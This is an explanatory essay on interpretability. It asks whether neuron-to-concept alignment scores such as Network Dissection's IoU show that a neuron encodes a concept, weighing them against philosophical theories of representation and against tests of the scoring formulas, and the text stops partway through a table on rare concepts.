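# Do neuron-to-concept alignment scores show that a neuron encodes a concept?

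## How a neuron is scored against a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "kitchen", through layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number for each input. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs are good, but nobody assigns a meaning to any neuron. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, look for such meanings afterwards. They often compare a neuron's numbers with labels for human concepts and report how well the two match.

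Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 photographs through an image classifier and finds a neuron whose output is high mostly when the photograph contains a dog. The researcher labels the neuron "dog" and attaches a score. Readers tend to conclude that the neuron picks out dogs and that the classifier relies on it to recognise them. How far the score supports these conclusions depends on how it was calculated.

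A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, called its activation. The unit fires when its activation exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses. The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which the researcher records activations, and a concept label marks whether a concept is present in an input. An alignment score is a number computed from the activations and the labels. The formulas vary, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that the methods of 19 earlier studies can all be expressed as a rule for comparing a list of activations with a list of labels for the same inputs.

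### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure that later work adapts. The researchers studied convolutional networks, which are image models whose units are filters that the network applies at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations per image, called an activation map, and each position counts as a separate input.

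The probing dataset, Broden, merges five image collections and covers 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most examples are labelled pixel by pixel, and one pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", so the concepts overlap in the dataset itself, whichever network is being tested.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
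2. Pool the unit's activations over all positions and all images, and set the threshold T so that P(activation > T) = 0.005. Each unit gets its own threshold and fires at the top 0.5% of positions.
3. Stretch the coarse activation map to the size of the label map, by interpolation, and mark the area where the unit fires.
4. Compare this area with the labelled region for a concept. Count the pixels that lie in both, over the whole dataset, and divide by the count of pixels that lie in at least one of them. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. Only images with labels of the concept's own category (objects, say, or textures) enter the count.
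5. Repeat for every concept, keep the one with the highest IoU, and report the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The label is therefore the best match among the concepts in Broden. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit which matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. When several descriptions fit a unit, the label depends on which concepts Broden includes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the work, shows a unit that human raters described as "windows" and the algorithm labelled "chequered".

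To check the labels, Bau and colleagues took units that people had already found interpretable, showed raters 15 images per unit with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The upper-layer result is reassuring about whether the labels describe what activates the units most strongly. But because raters saw only those activations, they could judge, for example, whether dogs appeared in them, but not how many other dogs failed to activate the unit.

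### The same counts, four scores

The following table uses invented counts for the dog neuron to help distinguish the two directions. The counts are of whole images instead of pixels.

| | Dog in the image | No dog in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Unit does not fire | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The IoU is 300 / (300 + 200 + 200), or 0.43. Purity, the share of the unit's firings in which the concept is present, is 300 / 500 = 0.60. Coverage, the share of the concept's instances on which the unit fires, is also 300 / 500 = 0.60, but the two are equal here only because the unit fires exactly as often as dogs occur. Accuracy, the share of all images on which the unit's firing matches the label, is (300 + 9,300) / 10,000 = 0.96. Most of that comes from images with no dog on which the unit doesn't fire. Dogs occur in 5% of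 the probing dataset (their base rate), so a unit that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.95.

Papers usually use the terms "precision" and "recall" instead of purity and coverage, but they differ on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, so they call purity "recall" and coverage "precision". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, uses the words the other way round. Both usages are legitimate, but a reader who compares "recall" across papers without checking the definitions can end up comparing purity with coverage, so this section uses the plainer words.

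IoU combines purity and coverage, and can never exceed the lower of the two: 1/IoU = 1/purity + 1/coverage − 1. Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold limits coverage, and therefore IoU. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels, a unit that fires on 0.5% of them can cover at most a tenth of the concept, so its IoU is at most 0.10 even if it fires only on the concept.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained. Given that ceiling on IoU, the first objection is weaker than it looks. The later version of the method provides an example. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted units as firing on the top 1% of positions and replaced human labels with a segmentation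 model, a network that outlines objects. One unit matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 9.0%, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplane photographs from photographs of other objects, in a different dataset, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of the accuracies on the two groups, where guessing gives 50%).

The complaint about the cut-off is harder to answer. In the table above, an IoU of 0.04 would require only 39 shared images (39 / 961 = 0.041), while two unrelated sets of 500 images drawn from 10,000 share 25 on average. A unit could pass as a dog detector even if 92% of the images it fired on had no dog. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by arguing that changing it affects the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. That is a good defence for comparing networks, but it gives little reason to trust the label on one neuron.

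### From single words to formulas and free vocabulary

A single concept may be too coarse to describe what a neuron responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the 0.5% threshold and the IoU but allows the label to be a logical formula. The search starts with the highest-scoring single concepts, uses AND, OR or AND NOT to add another concept to each, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats. For one unit, it found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Across the 512 units of one layer, the average best IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms.

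Some formulas correct the one-word label. Network Dissection's method labels one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-term formula scores 0.17. It lists pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, and the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Other formulas score well without naming what the unit responds to. One unit's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but a person has to look at the pictures to see that the unit detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

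The method also applies to text, where an input may be a word or a sentence. Mu and Andreas examined a network that classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its neurons fires mainly when the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not, and it pushes the output towards "contradiction". From this match, a researcher can correctly conclude that the neuron implements a crude shortcut.

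La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the fixed list with any concepts the user types in, which a segmentation model then outlines. One unit appeared to respond to shops or shop windows, but the standard dataset has no such label, so the search had returned "trade name" and "brand name". After they added the missing concepts, the formula included them and its IoU rose. However, the labels now contain the segmentation model's errors. For the strongest activations, formulas from human labels and formulas from model labels shared only 56% of their concepts, even though the average scores were about equal.

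### Neurons with several concepts, and other kinds of unit

Formulas with many ORs suggest that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. A polysemantic neuron may respond reliably to dogs and also to something unrelated, so the label "dog" would be correct but incomplete.

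A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this in small networks trained on artificial data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represents only the two most important features when all five occur often. When they occur rarely, it represents more than two, with some overlap. The same paper reports that neurons matching a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they could have other causes.

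If concepts do not line up with neurons, researchers can look for other units. One is a direction in activation space: a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, which again gives one number per input. A sparse autoencoder finds such units without labels. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active components out of a very large stock. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it takes the vector h of a layer's D activations and computes

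z = f(W_e h + b_e), then ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d),

where z has K entries, with K much larger than D. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b so that ĥ comes close to h while only a few entries of z are active for any one input. The network under study stays unchanged. Each entry of z is a latent, and researchers score latents much as they score neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that latents were easier to interpret, by an automated measure, than the units from comparable methods. But a latent arrives without a name. Someone still has to attach one, and the question about the dog neuron returns unchanged.

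Unlike a neuron, a concept vector is fitted to a concept chosen in advance. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept, records a layer's activations for both groups, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the technique, which lets a user define a concept with examples after the model has been trained. Because the vector is fitted to the concept, a good match on the examples used for fitting is not a discovery, and it does not settle what the direction tracks. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, so the vector may stand for "basketball" or for "orange".

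### What a reader may take the label to claim

The modest claim in "this is a dog neuron, IoU 0.43" is that one unit scores high on one probing dataset under one formula. We can establish this by counting, but counting doesn't show how much of the score could be due to chance.

A stronger claim is that the label is right, meaning that the unit responds to dogs and not to something that accompanies them. The counts cannot distinguish these two cases. If 500 of the 10,000 photographs show a lawn, and 300 of those also show a dog, a unit that fires on lawns produces the same table as the one above. Yan and colleagues give a medical example in which a network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays contains a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings a particular hospital puts on its images. Comparing scores might expose the mistake if someone had labelled the lawns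 or the markings, but often nobody has.

The remaining claim is that the network uses the unit as a sign of the concept. None of the scores described so far tests this, because none measures what happens after the unit fires. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what makes a unit fire from explanations of how its firing affects the output, and place almost all existing scores in the first group. In language research, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) similarly note in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that methods linking neurons to concepts do not in themselves reflect a neuron's importance to the model's performance. Bau and colleagues (2020) had to remove units from the network to find out whether a unit that fires on trees was spuriously correlated with them or had a causal role.

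Whether a neuron's label is correct is a separate question from whether the network uses the neuron. The classifier might depend heavily on its lawn unit to recognise dogs, even though the unit's label is wrong. It might also contain a unit that tracks dogs perfectly but that later layers don't use. In a feedforward network, cutting all of a neuron's outgoing connections would not change its activations or its alignment score.

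## What it would take for a neuron to encode a concept

Suppose we test a unit in an image classifier on 10,000 photographs. Of these, 500 show a dog, and in 350 of those the dog wears a lead or collar. Another 100 show leads or collars hanging in a shop, with no dog. The unit fires on all 600 of these photographs and no others, so its coverage of "dog" is 1, and its purity and IoU are both 500 / 600 = 0.83. That IoU is much higher than units in image models usually reach. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the unit encodes "dog", because they mean different things by "encode".

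### Similarity alone

The least demanding answer is that a unit encodes whichever concept best predicts its activation. Oikarinen and colleagues take the goal of an explanation to be a human-readable approximation of the function from inputs to activations. A good explanation describes which inputs produce a high activation and which don't. Yan and colleagues make the idea precise. They treat the neuron as a function f(x), which gives an activation for each input x, and the concept as a function c(x), which gives the probability that the concept is present in x. The neuron's concept is then

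ĉ = the member c of C that maximises sim(f, c),

where C is the set of candidate concepts and sim is any measure of similarity, such as accuracy or IoU. They defend the definition by its breadth. Many researchers hold that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can be used to classify inputs by that concept, and any standard measure of classification turns this criterion into a similarity function.

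The definition concerns all the inputs the network might receive, and the probing dataset only supplies an estimate. Some of the language around the definition suggests a stronger claim. Yan and colleagues, for example, ask whether a concept captures "the neuron's underlying function", and reduce this to whether sim(f, c) is high. That works if "function" means a mapping from inputs to activations. But sim(f, c) doesn't measure what later layers do with the activation, so it can't show what the neuron's function is in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood.

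For the unit in the example, the answer depends on the candidate labels. If they include "dog" and "dog accessory", "dog" scores higher of the two, with an IoU of 0.83 against 450 / 600 = 0.75. If they also include "dog or dog accessory", that label scores highest, with an IoU of 1. On the similarity view, the longer label is correct and "dog" approximates it.

### Extension and meaning

Philosophers distinguish a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which may well apply to exactly the same animals but don't mean the same thing. Freiesleben similarly distinguishes two ways of defining a concept. We can define "metro" by pointing to every metro system on earth, or "tree" by listing conditions such as having a stem and growing roots.

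The function c(x) records only which inputs a concept applies to. If two concepts apply to exactly the same inputs, they have the same function, so no similarity score can favour one of them. A defender of similarity scores can reply by widening the set of inputs. Every real animal with a heart may have kidneys, but a researcher can draw one that lacks them. The same remedy works for dogs and leads, since a researcher can photograph a lead without a dog. Adding inputs fails only for descriptions that agree on every possible input, like "triangle" and "polygon with three sides", and a researcher who wants to predict when a unit fires doesn't need to distinguish those.

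Extension is therefore a manageable problem for the similarity view, at least where researchers can make new inputs. A harder problem is that the view cannot account for errors by the unit.

### Information and error

Philosophers were asking what makes an internal state about one thing and not another long before neural networks existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) describes one family of causal answers, on which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.

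Fred Dretske gave an exact version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower given that knowledge alone. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if smoke never occurs without fire. By this standard, our unit's firing does not carry the information that a dog is present, because the probability of a dog when the unit fires is only 0.83. It does carry the information that a dog or a dog accessory is present. If we require only correlation instead of certainty, "dog" qualifies again, but so does "dog accessory", which is present in 75% of the photographs that make the unit fire and only 4.5% of all photographs.

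Dretske's strict definition is awkward because it makes information always true, while a representation may be false, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The person is wrong because their mental state has the content "cat" and the thing in the street is paper. If the state meant whatever causes it, its content would be "cat or windblown paper", and the person would have been right.

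Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If horses cause a certain mental state, and so do cows on dark nights, then a theory that equates content with cause implies that the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", and that nobody ever mistakes a cow for a horse. The label "dog or dog accessory" has the same defect. It fits our unit perfectly because under it every apparent error becomes a correct response.

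Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), relies on an asymmetry. Cows trigger the "horse" state only because horses do, so if horses stopped triggering it, cows would too, but horses would still trigger it if cows stopped. By this test, the label "dog" would be correct for the unit if leads set it off only because dogs do. The 10,000 photographs cannot establish this, because they don't show what would happen if someone broke one of the two connections.

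A related difficulty is determining which link in the causal chain the unit represents. A dog causes a pattern of light, which causes a pattern of pixels, which causes the unit to fire, and the firing could stand for any of the three. Philosophers call this the distality problem. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined 8 basic theories that try to determine content from causal probabilities alone, along with 240 hybrids. They call solving the disjunction and distality problems together "the hard problem". Alignment scores use even less information than these theories do, since they measure association and not causation.

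### The frog and the appeal to function

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but an experimenter can make the frog snap at pellets, and the same cells in its visual system respond to both. The response to a pellet is an error if the cells are fly detectors, but not if they are detectors of small, dark, moving things.

Ruth Millikan's answer appeals to function. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a trait's function is roughly what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A trait can therefore have a function it fails to perform. For example, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is defective because secreting it is still the gland's function. Millikan also distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkey calls, whose content depends on how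 other monkeys respond and on the circumstance in which that response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is the system that snaps and swallows. Swallowing helps the frog only if the thing is food, so the cells signal food, and the signal is wrong when a pellet triggers it.

In a neural network, the layers after the unit are its consumers, and training is a kind of selection. If later layers respond to the unit's firing by raising the probability of the output "dog", and training kept this arrangement because it reduced errors, then the unit's function is to indicate dogs, and its response to a lead on a hook is a mistake. This account can therefore justify the label "dog" even though "dog or dog accessory" has the higher score.

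But selection may not single out one content. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, describe the rival hypothesis that selection favoured frog eyes that locate black dots, and that snapping at black dots feeds the frog because flies look like black dots. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to teleological theories. The objection also applies to our unit, because if every lead in the training photographs was attached to a dog, training rewarded a response to leads just as it rewarded a response to dogs.

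How damaging this is depends on the alternatives. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that no account based on information or function can pick out contents as fine-grained as we usually assume, because the same relations hold between a mind and cows as between a mind and "cow stages", the brief slices of a cow's existence. An engineer doesn't need to know whether a unit encodes dogs or dog stages, since in practice the two always occur together. But dogs and leads can appear separately, so a classifier that confuses them will make errors that people notice.

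### Vehicle and content

So far we have assumed that the unit has one content and asked which it is. Philosophers call the internal item that carries a content its vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The phrase "dog neuron" also combines the two, which makes it easy to confuse what this neuron represents with which part of the network represents dogs. A pattern across hundreds of neurons could represent dogs even if none of those neurons has a high score for "dog".

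One vehicle can also carry several contents. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) distinguishes this from correlation between properties, since correlated properties can have separate vehicles and a single vehicle can carry unrelated ones. Our unit might therefore carry only "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or carry both "dog" and "dog accessory" and always be right, and the counts would be the same.

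### Freiesleben's two conditions

The philosophical accounts suggest that we should look at what the network does with a unit, and Freiesleben builds this into a definition. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: the part activates when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's functional role in the prediction.

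The standard for saying that a neuron encodes a concept is modelled on scientific representation. In Newton's law of gravity, the variable m represents mass, and increasing it increases the predicted pull on other bodies. Similarly, part of a network would represent addition if it became active whenever the network added and the network couldn't solve ordinary addition problems without it. Freiesleben argues that individual units mostly fail this standard, and ends with a challenge to find a network whose units coactivate with human concepts and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. Such a network would settle the matter in favour of representation.

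The challenge is stricter than the definition, which requires only that removing a unit change the concept's role. If a network spreads its recognition of dogs over ten units, removing one might lower the classifier's confidence slightly, which could satisfy the definition but not the challenge. Taken literally, Freiesleben's coactivation condition requires a unit to fire on instances of the concept but allows it to fire elsewhere, so a unit that fired at every photograph would meet it. Freiesleben's complaint about low IoU values suggests that the intended condition is stricter.

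Our unit fires at every dog, so it passes the test of coactivation. If removing it also makes the classifier worse at recognising dogs, it meets both of Freiesleben's conditions. But the same could happen if the unit responds to leads and collars, and the classifier relies on those as signs of dogs. In Freiesleben's summary, Florian Boge argues that neural networks do not learn concepts but "functional concept proxies", which take over a concept's role in inference in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A unit that responds to collars can stand in for "dog" in a collection of pet photographs but fail on wild dogs. Such a proxy can satisfy both conditions, so meeting them can show only that a unit plays the concept's role in one setting.

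### Harding's three criteria

Harding adds a criterion about error and describes a test for each part of the account. A layer's activations h(x) for the inputs x of some task represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations can misrepresent Z. Harding takes these criteria from philosophers of cognitive science and presents them as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

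To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from h(x). The quantity of interest is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, called its entropy, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's average loss, measured by cross-entropy, cannot fall below H(Z | h) in expectation. A low loss therefore guarantees that the mutual information is high. Both quantities describe the whole pattern of activations. A single activation taken on its own has no mutual information with anything, just as one flash of a lamp means nothing without a code.

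To test whether a system uses information about Z, the researcher alters an activation so that probes become less certain about Z but predict other properties almost as before. If the system's output gets worse, the system was using that information. We don't know how the later layers use the activations, so the probes stand in for those layers and should resemble them. If the later part of the network is linear, the probes should be too.

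To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activation so that the probes' predictions about Z move closer to the truth, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves, this shows that the original activation misrepresented Z. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the error arises because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, correcting the activation towards "noun" should raise the probability that the model assigns to "grammatical".

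Our unit easily passes the test for information, but the other two tests are hard to apply. They require us to change what the activation indicates about dogs without changing what it indicates about accessories. The unit gives only one number, and if that number is equally high for both, any change affects both. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a lead "dog", and lowering the unit's activation corrects the answer. The unit may have misrepresented the lead as a dog, or it may have represented the lead correctly and the later layers misclassified it. Lowering the activation would correct the answer in either case. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data and researchers cannot control for one while changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent, and it would be fair to conclude this about our unit.

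Philosophers disagree about whether the criterion of misrepresentation is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same condition on information and a related one on use, but rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds the criterion more useful. It applies Harding's criteria to a small network in which one variable tracks whether two items are the same, and finds it natural to say that the network misrepresents two items as the same when it gives a wrong answer. The error inside the network then helps explain the wrong answer. This is a good reason to keep the criterion for neuron labels, because researchers often want labels to explain a network's failures.

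### Dimensions from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain cells. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence into four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Their example is a neural response that seems to signal whether an apple is ripe. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Testing apples that stay green when ripe can separate the two.

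Three of the dimensions have formulas. Write s for the feature of interest, r for the response and n for another feature that might explain the response. For our unit, s is the presence of a dog, r is whether the unit fires and n is the presence of a dog accessory. The invented counts give these values, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Formula | What a high value means | Value for the unit |
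|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | I(s; r) / H(s) | We can infer the feature from the response | 0.86 |
| Specificity | I(s; r) / H(r) | The feature accounts for most of the variation in the response | 0.76 |
| Invariance | 1 − I(n; r \| s) / H(r \| s) | Given the feature, the response does not depend on n | 0 |
| Conditional sensitivity | I(s; r \| n) / H(s \| n) | The response is informative about the feature even when n is held fixed | 0.76 |

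The invariance of 0 stands out from the other figures. Among photographs without a dog, the unit fires exactly when a lead or collar is present, so accessories account for all the variation in firing that dogs leave unexplained. But among photographs without accessories, the unit separates dogs from everything else perfectly. This pattern suggests that the unit represents a mixture of dogs and accessories. Pohl and colleagues describe a similar controversy about cells in the parietal cortex that seem to represent number. Some studies found that the cells' responses also depend on the size of the items, which suggests a mixture of number and size.

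Functionality has no such formula, because whether the brain uses a response is a causal question. In one experiment cited in the paper, researchers stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and monkeys' reports of the motion they saw shifted towards that direction. Without a similar experiment on the classifier, the unit's functionality remains unknown.

The dimensions also show that a weak match does not rule out encoding. Suppose that dogs and accessories each appear in half the photographs, independently of each other, and that another unit fires when exactly one of the two is present. Knowing only whether the unit fires then gives us no information about whether a dog is present. But if we also know whether an accessory is present, we can tell for certain whether a dog is.

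Pohl and colleagues don't give a threshold above which a response counts as a representation, and they say they did not design the framework to answer the philosophical question of what a representation is. The results also depend on which features researchers include. If researchers had not labelled the leads, they could not have calculated invariance, and the unit would have looked like a good dog detector with some noise. The framework is most useful for identifying what evidence a claim still lacks. An alignment score gives evidence about sensitivity and specificity, but not about invariance or functionality.

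### The deflationary view

On a deflationary view, unlike all these accounts, there is no fact about what the unit encodes, and the label "dog" is a convenient summary of how the unit behaved on a dataset. The label is accurate for five out of every six firings. Whether to use it or a longer one depends on how much detail the researcher needs.

Some philosophers lean towards this view. Freiesleben mentions an earlier paper, written with colleagues, which argues that networks represent only conditional probabilities and that individual units do not represent human concepts. Harding allows that it may be entirely misleading to say that models represent language. If so, we could describe a network's arithmetic and its overall behaviour, but no intermediate description in terms of nouns, verbs or dogs would be true.

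Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish epistemic from ontic explanations. Epistemic explanations help people understand or predict something and may use idealisations that correspond to nothing real, while ontic explanations refer to entities that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that research into the mechanisms of networks should seek ontic explanations, and that such an explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's internal activations, so reproducing the model's outputs is not enough. On the deflationary view, a neuron's label is an epistemic tool and isn't meant to be an ontic explanation.

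The deflationary view is hard to refute because it is such a weak claim, but few researchers could limit themselves to it. A summary of a unit's responses to 10,000 photographs gives no reason by itself to expect any particular response to the next one. Anyone who uses the label "dog" to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph is assuming that the pattern has some stable basis in the network.

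### The case for similarity, and its price

The main attraction of the similarity view is that it makes predictions about new inputs without making claims about hidden contents. Anyone with the network and the labels can recompute the score, and a new photograph can prove a label wrong. Researchers can also correct the view's failures. Once someone notices the leads, they can add a label for them and score the unit again. The richer accounts are much harder to apply. Harding's tests require researchers to control for every other relevant property, and Harding calls the question of which probes resemble the later layers an open problem. An appeal to function requires a history of what training rewarded, which is complicated for modern language models because they go through several stages of training with different objectives.

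This is a good defence of similarity as a measurement, but as an account of encoding it gives up the idea that a unit can be wrong. On the similarity view, when our unit fires at a lead on a hook, the mismatch counts only against the label "dog". The best label is the one that leaves no mismatches, so a perfectly labelled unit cannot make mistakes. We then cannot explain why the classifier called a photograph of a lead "dog" by saying that the unit mistook the lead for a dog.

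The similarity view also leaves out what the network does with the neuron. In the X-ray example from Yan and colleagues, measuring similarity can reveal that the label "lung opacity" is wrong, provided that some images show the hospital's markings without the opacity or the reverse. But doctors may trust a diagnosis because the model appears to base it on lung opacity, and whether they are right to do so depends on how the neuron affects the diagnosis.

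## Testing the scoring formulas on neurons whose concept is known

Unless the right label scores higher than the wrong ones, alignment scores don't help people predict when a unit fires. For most units nobody can check this, because nobody knows the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues corrupted labels that fitted a unit well to see whether each score fell. They also studied units that training ties to a known concept, such as the output neurons of an image classifier.

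### One function of two lists

Each score from the 19 earlier studies can be written as a function s(a, c) of a unit's activations a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and a description's labels c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is the probability that the concept is present in input i. The studies differ in the function, the source of the labels, the probing dataset, and whether an input is a whole image, a pixel or a word.

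The same notation covers human checks like the one on Network Dissection's labels, where raters see only a unit's top activations. Let B(a) have a 1 for each input where the unit fires, and B(c) a 1 for each input where most raters see the concept. The result is then

B(a) · B(c) / ‖B(a)‖₁,

which is purity, with no measure of coverage.

Oikarinen and colleagues show why this matters with a probing dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron fires on the two dogs and the cat.

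| Label | Purity | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks the correct label, "pet", above the other labels. "Animal" gets the same purity score as "pet", even though the neuron doesn't fire for half of the animals, and "dog" and "cat" get the same coverage score as "pet".

### Removing and adding labels

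Two tests generalise the example. The missing-labels test simulates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets neuron, by changing each 1 in the list c to 0 with probability one half. The extra-labels test simulates a label that is too broad by changing each 0 to 1 with probability m / (n − m), where m of the n inputs have the concept. This doubles the number of positive labels on average.

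A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, ignored drops smaller than 0.001, and measured the share of units whose score fell. A score passed if this share exceeded 90% in both tests, for both real units and simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

The real units came from eight settings and included output neurons of image classifiers and of the language model GPT-2, hidden neurons of two image classifiers, and units trained to detect bird attributes such as wing colour. Some of the bird units were directions in activation space.

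The first two columns of figures in the table show averages for real units. The last column shows results from a separate test on units with known concepts, where 1 is perfect. "Reversed" means that the unit's activation is used to predict the label, whereas the standard version uses the label to predict the unit's firing.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
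| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC, reversed | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| Purity | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
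| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy, reversed | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| AUC, reversed | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
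| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

The first five scores pass, but they are not independent. F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, and it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird units, cosine similarity's result on known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation's stayed at 0.89. The next layer can cancel out a constant like this, so it has no functional importance, and correlation is the safer choice.

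Reversed AUPRC does well on real units but narrowly misses the pass mark on simulated ones, because it fails when a concept occurs in half the inputs. Weighted pointwise mutual information favours labels that are common among the top activations and penalises labels that are common across all inputs. Whether it passes depends on the size of the penalty.

### Why rare concepts cause failures

Most of the failures have one cause, which is easiest to see in a unit that fires exactly when its concept is present. Call the concept's base rate γ. With the correct label, all four of the following scores equal 1. With damaged labels they become:

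| Score | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Purity | 1/2 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | 1 − γ/2 | 1 − γ |

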